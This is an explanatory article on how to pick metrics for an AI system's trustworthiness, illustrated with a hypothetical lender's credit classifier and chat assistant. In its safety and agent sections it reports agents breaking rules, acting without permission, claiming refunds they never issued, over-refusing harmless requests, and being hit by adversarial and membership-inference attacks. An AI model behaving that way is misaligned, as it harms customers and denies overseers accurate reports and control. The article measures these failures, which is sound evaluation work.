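# Choosing metrics that cover the trustworthiness of an AI system in a given setting

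## What does it mean to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy?

An AI system is trustworthy for a particular use when the people who rely on it for that use have good reason to. It should be right often enough, treat people fairly, keep working on unusual or hostile input, protect personal data, avoid causing injury or loss, and leave enough of a record for somebody to check it. Measuring trustworthiness means collecting evidence about these qualities, mostly as numbers, before the system goes into use and while it runs. Governments, standards bodies and research groups have published lists of the qualities, and researchers have devised many measures for them, but nobody has published a general rule for choosing the few measures that a given bank or hospital should use.

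The phrase "for a particular use" matters because a program that translates menus well may be a poor choice for contracts. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It takes this definition from an international quality standard.

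*Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude towards something, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that thing. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) describes trust as an expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. People may trust a fluent chatbot that makes up half its answers, or distrust a credit model that outperforms the loan officer, so a survey of users' confidence does not measure trustworthiness. The summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) predicts that trustworthy systems will cultivate public trust, but this could turn out false in a given case. Some philosophers add that nobody can trust a machine in the full sense, because a machine has no goodwill towards anyone,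 and that trust belongs to the people and institutions behind it. The term "justified reliance" avoids that dispute, because people can have good reason to rely on an object, such as a bridge, that has no goodwill.

### A lender with two systems

A hypothetical consumer lender uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to predict from income, debts and repayment history whether an applicant will fail to repay. If the predicted risk is too high, the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant can ask a chat assistant built on a large language model to explain why. The two systems fail in different ways. The classifier can overstate the risk of one group of applicants. The assistant can insult an applicant, invent a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal, or repeat details from somebody else's file. OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks, names credit decisions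 and customer service among the uses its examiners should expect to find. It has one set of principles for models that neither generate content nor act as agents, and a newer framework aimed mainly at those that do, so a bank with both systems would have to consult both documents. The stakes are high for the applicant. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord group loan approval with medical diagnosis and hiring, at the opposite end from music recommendations and route planning.

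### The basic terms

The field lacks a unified terminology for measuring trustworthiness, as *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) notes. NIST writes of characteristics, the European Union's experts of requirements, and others of dimensions, principles or perspectives. The paper's survey of earlier work includes HELM, a broad evaluation of language models, which lists fairness and robustness among its seven "metrics", though elsewhere these are the qualities that metrics are supposed to measure. The word *aspect* can stand for all of these terms, meaning one of the qualities that make up trustworthiness, such as fairness.

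A *setting* is the combination of a system's use, users, affected people, environment and rules. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to write most of this down before they measure anything. If the lender has its own staff use the assistant instead of applicants, the setting changes even though the software stays the same. Staff can look up the real reason for a refusal and notice if the assistant invented one, which applicants can't do.

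A *construct* is a quality that someone wants to measure but cannot observe directly. For the lender, one construct is equal treatment of applicants who are equally likely to repay. The lender cannot observe directly whether it achieves this, because it never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The lender therefore needs a *metric*, a defined rule that turns observations of the system into a number or a category. One candidate is conditional statistical parity, which appears in NIST's public catalogue of measures. Roughly, it compares how often two groups receive a favourable prediction among people who are alike in chosen respects, such as women and men in the same income band with similar debts. A metric's definition matters more than its name, because different metrics can share a name. The same catalogue has two metrics called "attack success rate". One is the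 fraction of test cases in which an attacker correctly links a person's identity or sensitive attributes to a model or dataset. The other is the percentage of adversarial inputs (inputs built to cause errors) that the model misclassifies. To interpret a reported "attack success rate of 4%", the lender would need to know which definition was used.

A *benchmark* specifies the test material as well as the metric. CrowS-Pairs, also in the catalogue, is a collection of sentence pairs with a score for how often a language model prefers the more stereotyped sentence. The lender could run it on a model behind the assistant but not on the classifier, which doesn't take sentences as input.

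A *metric set* is all the metrics an evaluator picks to judge one system in one setting. The lender's metric set might consist of a comparison of approval rates, the success rate of attacks meant to leak applicants' data, and the share of the assistant's explanations that match the actual basis for the classifier's decisions.

### Four lists of aspects

One way to choose metrics is to take a published list of aspects of trustworthiness and find a metric for each. Four lists come up often, two from public bodies and two from research on language models.

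NIST names seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness with harmful bias managed. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists a different seven: transparency, accountability, privacy and data governance, technical robustness and safety, diversity and fairness, human agency and oversight, and the well-being of society and the environment.

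The other two lists exist to support tests. *TrustLLM* sets out principles for language models in eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from eight perspectives. Three are kinds of robustness: to adversarial text, to text unlike the training data, and to misleading worked examples in the prompt. The other five are toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics and fairness.

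| Aspect | NIST | European Commission | *TrustLLM* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | yes | yes, with diversity | yes | yes, plus stereotype bias |
| Privacy | yes | yes, with data governance | yes | yes |
| Robustness | under validity | yes, with safety | yes | three separate items |
| Safety | yes | yes, with robustness | yes | toxicity only |
| Security | yes | under robustness | attacks under safety | attacks under robustness |
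| Correct output | under validity | under robustness | truthfulness | no item |
| Transparency, accountability | yes | yes | principles only, no tests | no item |
| Human oversight | no item | yes | no item | no item |
| Societal and environmental well-being | no item | yes | no item | no item |
| Machine ethics | no item | no item | yes | yes |

Fairness, privacy and some form of robustness appear everywhere, and documents written for organisations agree on more than these three. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis that condensed 200 AI ethics documents into 17 principles. The five most common were transparency, reliability and safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord find much the same overlap between NIST, the European group and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles date from 2019.

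The language-model tests leave out two of those five recurring principles, transparency and accountability. The benchmark in *TrustLLM* covers only the other six of its eight dimensions, although *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that it includes over 30 datasets and 16 models. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) later tested language models on the same six aspects, and Wang and colleagues also include neither transparency nor accountability. This is probably for a practical reason. These benchmarks send prompts to a model and score its replies, but accountability depends largely on the organisation. An assistant's replies can't establish who is responsible for a wrong refusal or whether an appeal can change the decision. A lender that used one of these benchmarks as its whole metric set would therefore leave out both principles without having decided to.

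Comparing headings can also mislead, by overstating or understating the differences between lists. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares five lists, these four and one more, and counts human oversight as appearing in only one. That is true of the headings, but NIST includes people's ability to intervene in a misbehaving system or shut it down under safety, and the NIST core has separate entries for human oversight processes and environmental impact. The American and European lists are more alike than they look in that paper's table.

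Some frameworks use the same heading for different things. Under fairness, the European Commission asks that systems be accessible to people with disabilities and that developers involve those affected, while Wang and colleagues test for gaps in a model's performance between demographic groups. A system could pass Wang and colleagues' tests and still fail the Commission's requirements. NIST makes nearly the same point, noting that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be one that some disabled people cannot use at all. The meaning of "machine ethics" varies even more. Wang and colleagues use it for whether a model can recognise that an act is wrong, including when a prompt is written to persuade it otherwise. *TrustLLM* uses it more broadly. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) divides that broader meaning into agreement with general ethical standards,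 behaviour in particular ethical situations, and "emotional awareness", which includes a model's understanding of its own abilities and of human feelings. Neither meaning of machine ethics applies to the lender's classifier.

The lists change over time. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework, so what goes on an official list is partly a political decision. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The OCC explains that the US government now uses "super intelligence" (SI) for everything it used to call "artificial intelligence". New kinds of system also prompt changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) regroups the familiar aspects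 into four themes for systems that revise themselves. It adds a requirement that apparent improvements be real and last, and it emphasises controllability, which is whether authorised people can still correct the system after it has changed.

### The selection problem

A list of aspects can remind an evaluator of harms they might otherwise forget, but it is not a metric set. NIST says that the full list of characteristics rarely applies in any one setting, and that including a metric in its catalogue is not a judgment of the metric's suitability. The evaluator still has to choose a metric set for the given system and setting that is valid, covers the harms that matter, is feasible with the available resources, and supports a decision.

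A little notation makes this more exact. Let $H$ be the harms and requirements that matter in the setting. For each available metric $m$, let $V(m)$ be the part of $H$ about which $m$ gives valid evidence, and let $c(m)$ be its cost. With a budget $B$, the evaluator wants a set $M$ whose total cost stays within $B$ and whose coverage,

$$\text{coverage}(M) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{m \in M} V(m)\right|}{|H|},$$

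is as high as possible, plus a rule that turns the resulting scores into an action. This is a simplification. Validity comes in degrees, two weak metrics may be good evidence together, and the harms are not equally bad, so a serious version would weight them. The NIST core supplies the raw material for weights when it asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. But the simple version does show where the work lies. Once somebody has written down $H$ and $V$, picking $M$ is a calculation. Writing them down is the hard part.

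Validity, or *construct validity*, is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is named after. A good result on CrowS-Pairs is some evidence about stereotypes in English sentences, but very little evidence that the lender's assistant explains refusals as clearly to an applicant with poor English as to a fluent one.

A long list of metrics can still lack coverage. If the assistant can read out another applicant's debts, ten fairness metrics for the classifier leave a *coverage gap*, a harm that matters and that no chosen metric would reveal. The NIST core tells organisations to start with the most significant risks when they select metrics, and to document any risks they will not or cannot measure. This record lets a reader tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

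The time and effort a measurement takes matter because the most informative measurements often take a lot of both. NIST lists a method for finding out whether explanations help people, which compares how accurately they do a task with and without them. This method needs human participants, their informed consent and possibly ethical approval, whereas a benchmark can be run on a computer in an afternoon.

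The lender has to decide whether to approve, restrict, repair or give up the system, and a table of scores is not enough to make that decision. In the scores that Steinle reproduces from the 2023 tests of OpenAI's models, where higher is better, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on adversarial robustness (64.0 to 56.7) but worse on fairness (63.7 to 77.6). To judge which model is more trustworthy, somebody has to say how much fairness a gain in robustness is worth in the given setting, or set a *threshold*, a value that a metric must reach before the system may go into use. NIST leaves both the choice of metrics and the exact thresholds to human judgment.

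## What do the common metrics for each aspect measure?

Most trustworthiness metrics are fractions. A tester runs the system on a set of cases, counts those that meet some condition, and divides by the total. The condition determines which failures the metric can reveal. The numbers given for the lender are hypothetical. In the formulas, $F(x)$ is the classifier's decision on application $x$ (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), $y$ is the loan's outcome (1 if repaid, 0 if not), and $G$ is the applicant's group.

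### Fairness

The best-known fairness metrics compare groups. Suppose the lender runs its classifier on 100 past borrowers from group A and 100 from group B, and it already knows who repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 80 | 60 |
| Approvals among them | 72 | 54 |
| Borrowers who did not repay | 20 | 40 |
| Approvals among them | 5 | 10 |
| All approvals | 77 | 64 |
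| Correct decisions | 87 | 84 |

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates:

$$\Pr[F(x)=1 \mid G=A] = \Pr[F(x)=1 \mid G=B].$$

Statistical parity compares approval rates across groups without the conditions used in conditional statistical parity. Here the rates are 77% and 64%, a gap of 13 points. Exact parity is rare, so practitioners often use a rule of thumb instead. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes it as requiring the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. The lender passes, since 64/77 is 83%. But the formula doesn't include the actual outcome, $y$, so the lender could reach perfect parity by approving the 77 safest borrowers in group A and 77 chosen at random in group B, many of whom would then default.

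*Equalized odds* brings the outcome in. It requires equal approval rates among people who repaid, and equal approval rates among people who did not:

$$\Pr[F(x)=1 \mid y=k,\, G=A] = \Pr[F(x)=1 \mid y=k,\, G=B] \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1.$$

The lender satisfies equalized odds exactly. In both groups, it approves 90% of those who repaid (72 of 80 and 54 of 60) and 25% of those who did not. Yet the same 200 decisions miss demographic parity by 13 points. In general, several common fairness definitions cannot all hold at once. The weakness of equalized odds is that it requires $y$, so it leaves out any creditworthy people in group B whom the lender wrongly refused.

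*Accuracy disparity*, in the form that Cresswell (2025) gives in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups:

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \max_{a,b}\,\bigl[\text{acc}(F, D_a) - \text{acc}(F, D_b)\bigr],$$

where $D_a$ is the test data from group $a$. The lender's figure is 3 points. This metric counts every error alike. If all the errors in group A were loans that went bad and all the errors in group B were refusals of people who would have repaid, the disparity could still be zero.

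Any of these comparisons can also show little difference between women and men, or between old and young people, even when older women fare badly. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) puts metrics that consider several sensitive attributes together in a separate class, "intersectional" fairness.

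### Robustness

A tester can check how well the system performs on the worst input an attacker could construct, or when conditions change without an attack.

For the worst case, the tester fixes a distance $r$ and counts a decision as correct only if it stays correct for every input within that distance of the original:

$$\text{RobAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F(x) = y_i \text{ for every } x \text{ within } r \text{ of } x_i\bigr].$$

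Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the lender, "within $r$" might mean that no figure on the application changes by more than 2%. Testers can't try every such change, so they usually run an attack, which is a search for the permitted change that raises the model's error the most. Suppose the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, and the attack finds changes that make it wrong on 150 of those. Worst-case accuracy is then at most 75%. It may be lower, because a better search might find more errors.

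The alternative is to prove that no permitted change alters a given decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that can do this by treating the question as an exact optimisation problem. If such a method certifies 600 of the lender's correct decisions, worst-case accuracy is at least 60%, which puts the true figure between 60% and 75%. These methods can take a long time to run. Many of the problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly, although Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one major class have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. The lender could reasonably hope to certify a small credit model, but it will probably have only attacks for testing the large language model behind its assistant.

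Neither number covers anything beyond $r$. An applicant who invents an employer has moved much further than 2%.

For ordinary change, the usual metric is a ratio of accuracies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\, 1\right).$$

They applied it to 15 language models working as agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. Most models did almost as well with the failures and new formats as without them. Many had more trouble with rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", which is odd because rewording, unlike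 a timeout, is not a real obstacle. The ratio doesn't show how well a system did before the changes, so a system that falls from 80% to 72% and one that falls from 40% to 36% both score 0.9.

### Privacy

*Differential privacy* is a property of the training procedure. Call that procedure $M$; it takes a dataset and, with some randomness, produces a model. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

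$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In words, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. For example, let $S$ be the set of models that would lead a certain attacker to conclude "this applicant was in the training data". Suppose the attacker reaches that conclusion 1% of the time when the applicant was not in the data. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the attacker can reach it at most 2.7% of the time when the applicant was in the data. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which has no effect.

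The claim that a system "uses differential privacy" means little without the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. NIST gives the example of a software vendor that guarantees nobody can ever re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy doesn't support that guarantee, because it limits how much one person's data can change the probability of an output but does not bring the risk to zero. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) partly to help organisations judge such promises.

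Developers usually obtain the guarantee by capping how much any single example can change the model at each training step and then adding random noise. Both steps have side effects on fairness and robustness. Cresswell notes that no later processing of the model's output can weaken the guarantee, but it applies only to data that went through $M$. If the lender's assistant looks up customer files while it talks to applicants, it can reveal another customer's debts, however small $\varepsilon$ was in training.

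The other common privacy metric is the success rate of a *membership inference attack*, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. A simple attack guesses that a record is a "member" of the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. The tester runs the attack on both members and non-members and reports the share of correct guesses, where 50% is chance if the two groups are the same size. Many testers instead report the AUC, the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member.

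A failed attack proves little because, as Cresswell puts it, a stronger one could always exist. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, which earlier researchers had found needed too much computation at this scale, can succeed on pre-trained language models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduced a simple attack on models that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on private data. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with the original and makes use of the fact that words both models predict correctly reveal little about the training data. It beat earlier attacks on most of the models and datasets tested, so an audit of such a model with an older attack may have seriously underestimated the leak.

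Even with a strong attack, average accuracy can be misleading. If an attacker identifies 20 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 980 and for 1,000 non-members, about 1,010 of the 2,000 answers will be right. That is 50.5%, close to chance, even though 20 people have lost their privacy. Accuracy can also overstate the privacy loss. If the members' records are all older than the non-members', an attacker can score well by using the date alone. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC fail to measure how much a language model has memorised, and calls for a shared benchmark with several metrics that artefacts in the data cannot distort.

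*Guarantees* therefore differ from *attack-based estimates* in the same way for privacy as for robustness. An attack can show that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out. A guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is loose, so a model with $\varepsilon = 8$ may leak almost nothing in practice. An evaluator with both has a lower and an upper bound on the weakness, while one with only a failed attack has no upper bound.

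### Safety

For a system that produces text, the basic safety metric is the share of its outputs that are harmful. One example among the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected is the HONEST score, the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. A model that refuses to answer anything scores perfectly on such a metric, so testers look at refusals as well. If $H$ is a set of harmful requests and $B$ a set of harmless ones,

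$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals in } H}{|H|}, \qquad \text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals in } B}{|B|}.$$

Suppose the lender's assistant refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests (95%) and 30 of 200 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "how do I kill a pending payment?" (15%). Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how often real customers make each kind of request, which neither rate measures. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs the refusal rate with an "attack success rate" for hostile prompts, another use of that name.

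Rates also treat a rude reply and a leaked bank statement as one failure each. Engineers in older fields deal with this by multiplying likelihood by severity. Rabanser and colleagues adapt the idea to agents:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - \Pr[\text{violation}] \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where a violation is a breach of a rule such as "verify the customer's identity", and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to whether a language model acting as judge rates it low, medium or high. In their customer-service tests the most common violation was a wrong amount, for instance an incorrect charge or refund. Newer models broke the rules much less often.

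A single product of likelihood and severity can't distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. If one agent commits 40 low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks and another commits 10 high-severity ones, both score 0.99. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that, commonly, most of an agent's failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and leave it out of their overall reliability score.

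Qi and colleagues list the *catastrophic event rate*, the share of whole tasks that end in unacceptable harm, and say that many teams tolerate only rates below 0.1% in safety-critical uses. Showing that an agent's rate is below 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 independent trials without a catastrophe. After only 1,000 such trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

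### Transparency

The main numerical metric here is the *fidelity* of an explanation, which is how closely it matches what the model really does. Cresswell illustrates this with LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions. LIME fits a simple weighted sum that imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case. For a refused applicant, it would make many slightly altered copies of the application, run the classifier on each, and find the few weights that best reproduce the results. The weights are the explanation: debts counted heavily against this applicant, income slightly in favour. If $g_x$ is the simple model fitted around $x$, one way to write its fidelity is

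$$\text{fidelity}(x) = \Pr_{z \text{ near } x}\bigl[g_x(z) = F(z)\bigr].$$

If the simple model reproduces the classifier's decision on 92 of 100 altered applications, fidelity is 0.92. This name is ambiguous too, since Rismani and colleagues found a "fidelity score" that instead measures how much a model's performance drops when the tester hides the features the explanation identifies as important.

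A faithful explanation may still be useless to the applicant, who may not know what a weight of −0.6 on "revolving utilisation" means. Researchers therefore also ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made". These ratings can disagree completely with measures of faithfulness, because people may give excellent ratings to a false explanation in plain language. Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

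Evaluators assess much of transparency by checking whether certain documents exist and whether people can access them, rather than by calculating a number. McCormack and Bendechache describe two such schemes. One, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is a long list of indicators for the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. The other covers five areas: intended use, how the developers built the algorithm, ethical considerations, technical validation, and caveats about deployment. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, also requires an organisation to keep records of the type of algorithm and how it was trained, evaluated and refined.

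An evaluator can count the ticks on a checklist and report "18 of 20", but the two missing items might be where the training data came from and how an applicant can appeal. A tick also shows only that a document exists. Someone who knows the system has to read the document to find out whether it is true. Different readers also need different documents. McCormack and Bendechache cite research in which engineers and legal experts required different kinds of transparency.

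### Uncertainty

Cresswell counts uncertainty among five core aspects of trustworthy AI, though none of the four published lists of aspects gives it its own heading. Under this aspect, a system should indicate when it might be wrong, so that people know when to check.

*Calibration* compares stated probabilities with what happens. The tester sorts cases into bins by stated probability and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

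$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{o}_b - \bar{c}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ cases, $\bar{c}_b$ is the average stated probability in it, and $\bar{o}_b$ is how often the event occurred. Say the lender's classifier gives 100 borrowers a 10% risk of default, and 10 of them default. It gives another 100 a 30% risk, and 40 default. The error is half of 0 plus half of 0.1, or 0.05.

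A classifier that gave all 200 borrowers a 25% risk would have a calibration error of zero, because 50 of them defaulted, but its predictions would not distinguish the borrowers who defaulted from those who did not. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and how well the predictions separate these two groups. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for none), so lower is better. The original classifier scores 0.17, compared with 0.1875 for the one that gives every borrower a 25% risk.

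Rabanser and colleagues found this gap between calibration and usefulness when they asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the models got no better at separating their successes from their failures, and some of the newest got worse.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. With a permitted error rate $\alpha$,

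$$\Pr[y \in C(x)] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for case $x$. To get 90% coverage, the lender could set aside 99 borrowers whose outcomes it knows. For each it computes a score for how badly the true outcome fits the classifier's prediction, for example one minus the probability that the classifier gave to that outcome. It sorts the scores and notes the 90th smallest. For a new applicant it then includes every outcome whose score is no higher than that. The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new applicant resembles the 99, their true score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions in the ranking, and 90 of those positions are inside the limit. When the set comes out as "will repay, won't repay", the classifier can't decide and a loan officer should.

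The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all applicants. If group A makes up 80% of applicants and gets 95% coverage, group B can get as little as 70% without breaking the guarantee. Unlike differential privacy, which holds for any data, conformal coverage depends on new cases resembling the old ones, so a recession could suddenly invalidate it.

### Agents

If the lender lets its assistant take actions, such as moving a payment date, sending documents or closing an account, the obvious metric is the share of requests it completes. This is an *outcome metric*, which measures only the final state, so it counts a request as a success if the assistant moves the right payment date but skips the identity check. A *process metric* measures the steps along the way, such as unsafe tool calls or actions taken without permission.

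Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, combine the two kinds in a metric called Completion under Policy. Over $T$ tasks,

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no policy violations in task } t],$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 otherwise. An assistant that completes 80 of 100 requests but breaks a rule in 24 of those 80 has a completion rate of 80% and a CuP of 56%. Levy and colleagues tested three open agents on office software with rules such as "ask before deleting a record". Average completion was 24.3% and average CuP 15.0%. They also report a Risk Ratio, the number of violations of each kind divided by the number of policies of that kind, which shows where the trouble is.

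Those agents were weak by current standards, but much stronger ones have the same problem. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) ran 14 recent models through 47 simulations, based on real cases, in which an agent helps a patient deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but it broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921. Of those 254 runs, it lacked a necessary permission in 164, acted or sent a message without evidence in 126, and did something explicitly forbidden in 88, with some runs in more than one category. The choice of metric also changes how models compare. Claude Opus 5 leads Grok 4.6 by 81.6% to 66.0% when only outcomes count, but both pass 52.5% of runs when they must also follow the rules.

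Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that between 27% and 78% of the successes that three models achieved on a customer-service benchmark concealed some violation. They check what the agent says as well as what it does, asking whether it:

- followed the policy,
- described the policy correctly,
- did what it claimed to have done,
- reported the data that it had actually retrieved.

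A claim to have issued a refund that never went out fails the third check, even if the customer was not entitled to one.

Cao and colleagues used a language model to judge these points, and such judges make mistakes. *BABA-Bench* uses a program to check permissions and evidence, so its verdicts are repeatable, but it leaves 134 rules about conduct out of the grade because they need judgment. Process metrics in general catch only breaches of rules that somebody wrote down in a form that a program or judge can apply, so an agent that takes a harmful action nobody thought to forbid will pass.

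The unit of counting also matters. Qi and colleagues distinguish violations per step from harm per task. Suppose the lender's assistant handles 50 conversations of 20 steps each and commits 10 violations, every one in a different conversation. It has broken a rule in 1% of its steps but in 20% of its conversations, and customers will care about the second rate. Qi and colleagues also recommend *trace coverage*, the share of actions for which a complete record exists, because nobody can compute the other process metrics from incomplete logs.

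Agents also vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task five times and scored its consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that the agent completes in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. A task it fails every time scores a perfect 1, because the formula measures only how repeatable the outcome is. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

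### Where metrics are plentiful and where they are scarce

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers and sorted them by ethical principle. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of them, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. Seven other principles, including responsibility, dignity and sustainability, share about 10%. The figures overlap slightly because some measures fall under two principles. McCormack and Bendechache also find that fairness has the most metrics. Some of these were made specifically for loan approval, including one whose inventors proposed levels of acceptable fairness.

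Transparency comes second in the count by Rismani and colleagues, but McCormack and Bendechache say it lacks standards and research into evaluation criteria. The two surveys can both be right, because papers on explanations propose many measures, from fidelity scores to questionnaires, but there is no agreement on which to use or even on what counts as an explanation of an opaque model.

The count is less informative about robustness and safety. Neither is one of the eleven principles, so measures of them could be counted only under a broader one such as "non-maleficence", the duty to do no harm. The search also ended in early 2024, before most of the agent metrics described here existed. Robustness has some of the most exact metrics available, so the 10% is not evidence that it lacks them.

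Few metrics measure accountability, human oversight or effects on society. Most of the measures that Rismani and colleagues found apply to the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%), but accountability mostly concerns neither. Qi and colleagues list two metrics of oversight for agents: how often an attempt to interrupt the agent succeeds, and how long a person takes to step in after an alert. McCormack and Bendechache say there is no established metric for accessible design, which the European Commission counts as part of fairness.

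Only 26.9% of the 791 measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers behind those measures discussed a suitable threshold. Most of the criteria concern fairness. For transparency, Rismani and colleagues found criteria such as "good explanations should be sparse", with no indication of how sparse.

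## How can one tell whether a metric measures the aspect it is named after?

A threshold is of little use if the metric doesn't measure what its name suggests. If the lender requires its assistant to score 90% on a "bias" benchmark before launch, but the questions mainly test whether a model can read a short passage carefully, the lender has set a minimum for reading ability. Evaluators can't detect this from the metric's formula, so they need other evidence that the metric measures what it should (construct validity). Psychologists have had the same problem since the 1950s with qualities such as intelligence and depression, and most of the methods for checking this come from them.

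### Kinds of evidence

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, explain these methods with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire. A researcher can compare patients' scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses, or with what happens to the patients later. The researcher can also compare the questions with the official symptoms of depression. A 1982 study did this and found that the questionnaire covered six of nine symptoms well and two in part, and left out agitation entirely. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this way of thinking to fairness in computer systems. For the lender, the main kinds of validity lead to questions like these:

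| Kind of validity | Question about a safety or fairness score |
|---|---|
| Face | Would a loan officer who read the test items agree that they concern unfair treatment? |
| Content | Does the test of harmful replies include invented reasons and leaked debts as well as insults? |
| Ecological | Do the test prompts resemble what refused applicants really write? |
| Predictive | Do assistants with better scores cause fewer justified complaints after launch? |
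| Convergent | Do models that do well on this bias benchmark also do well on others? |
| Discriminant | Does the bias score differ from a score for reading comprehension? |

A metric has face validity if it looks sensible to an expert. This is easy to achieve and is only weak evidence that the metric measures the aspect it is named after. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may only measure politeness, and that a test of calibration may only measure verbosity. Either test could still have face validity.

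Since the psychologist Samuel Messick's work in the 1980s, the usual view has been that all these kinds of evidence contribute to a single judgment about whether a particular interpretation of a score, such as "this assistant won't help with fraud", is justified.

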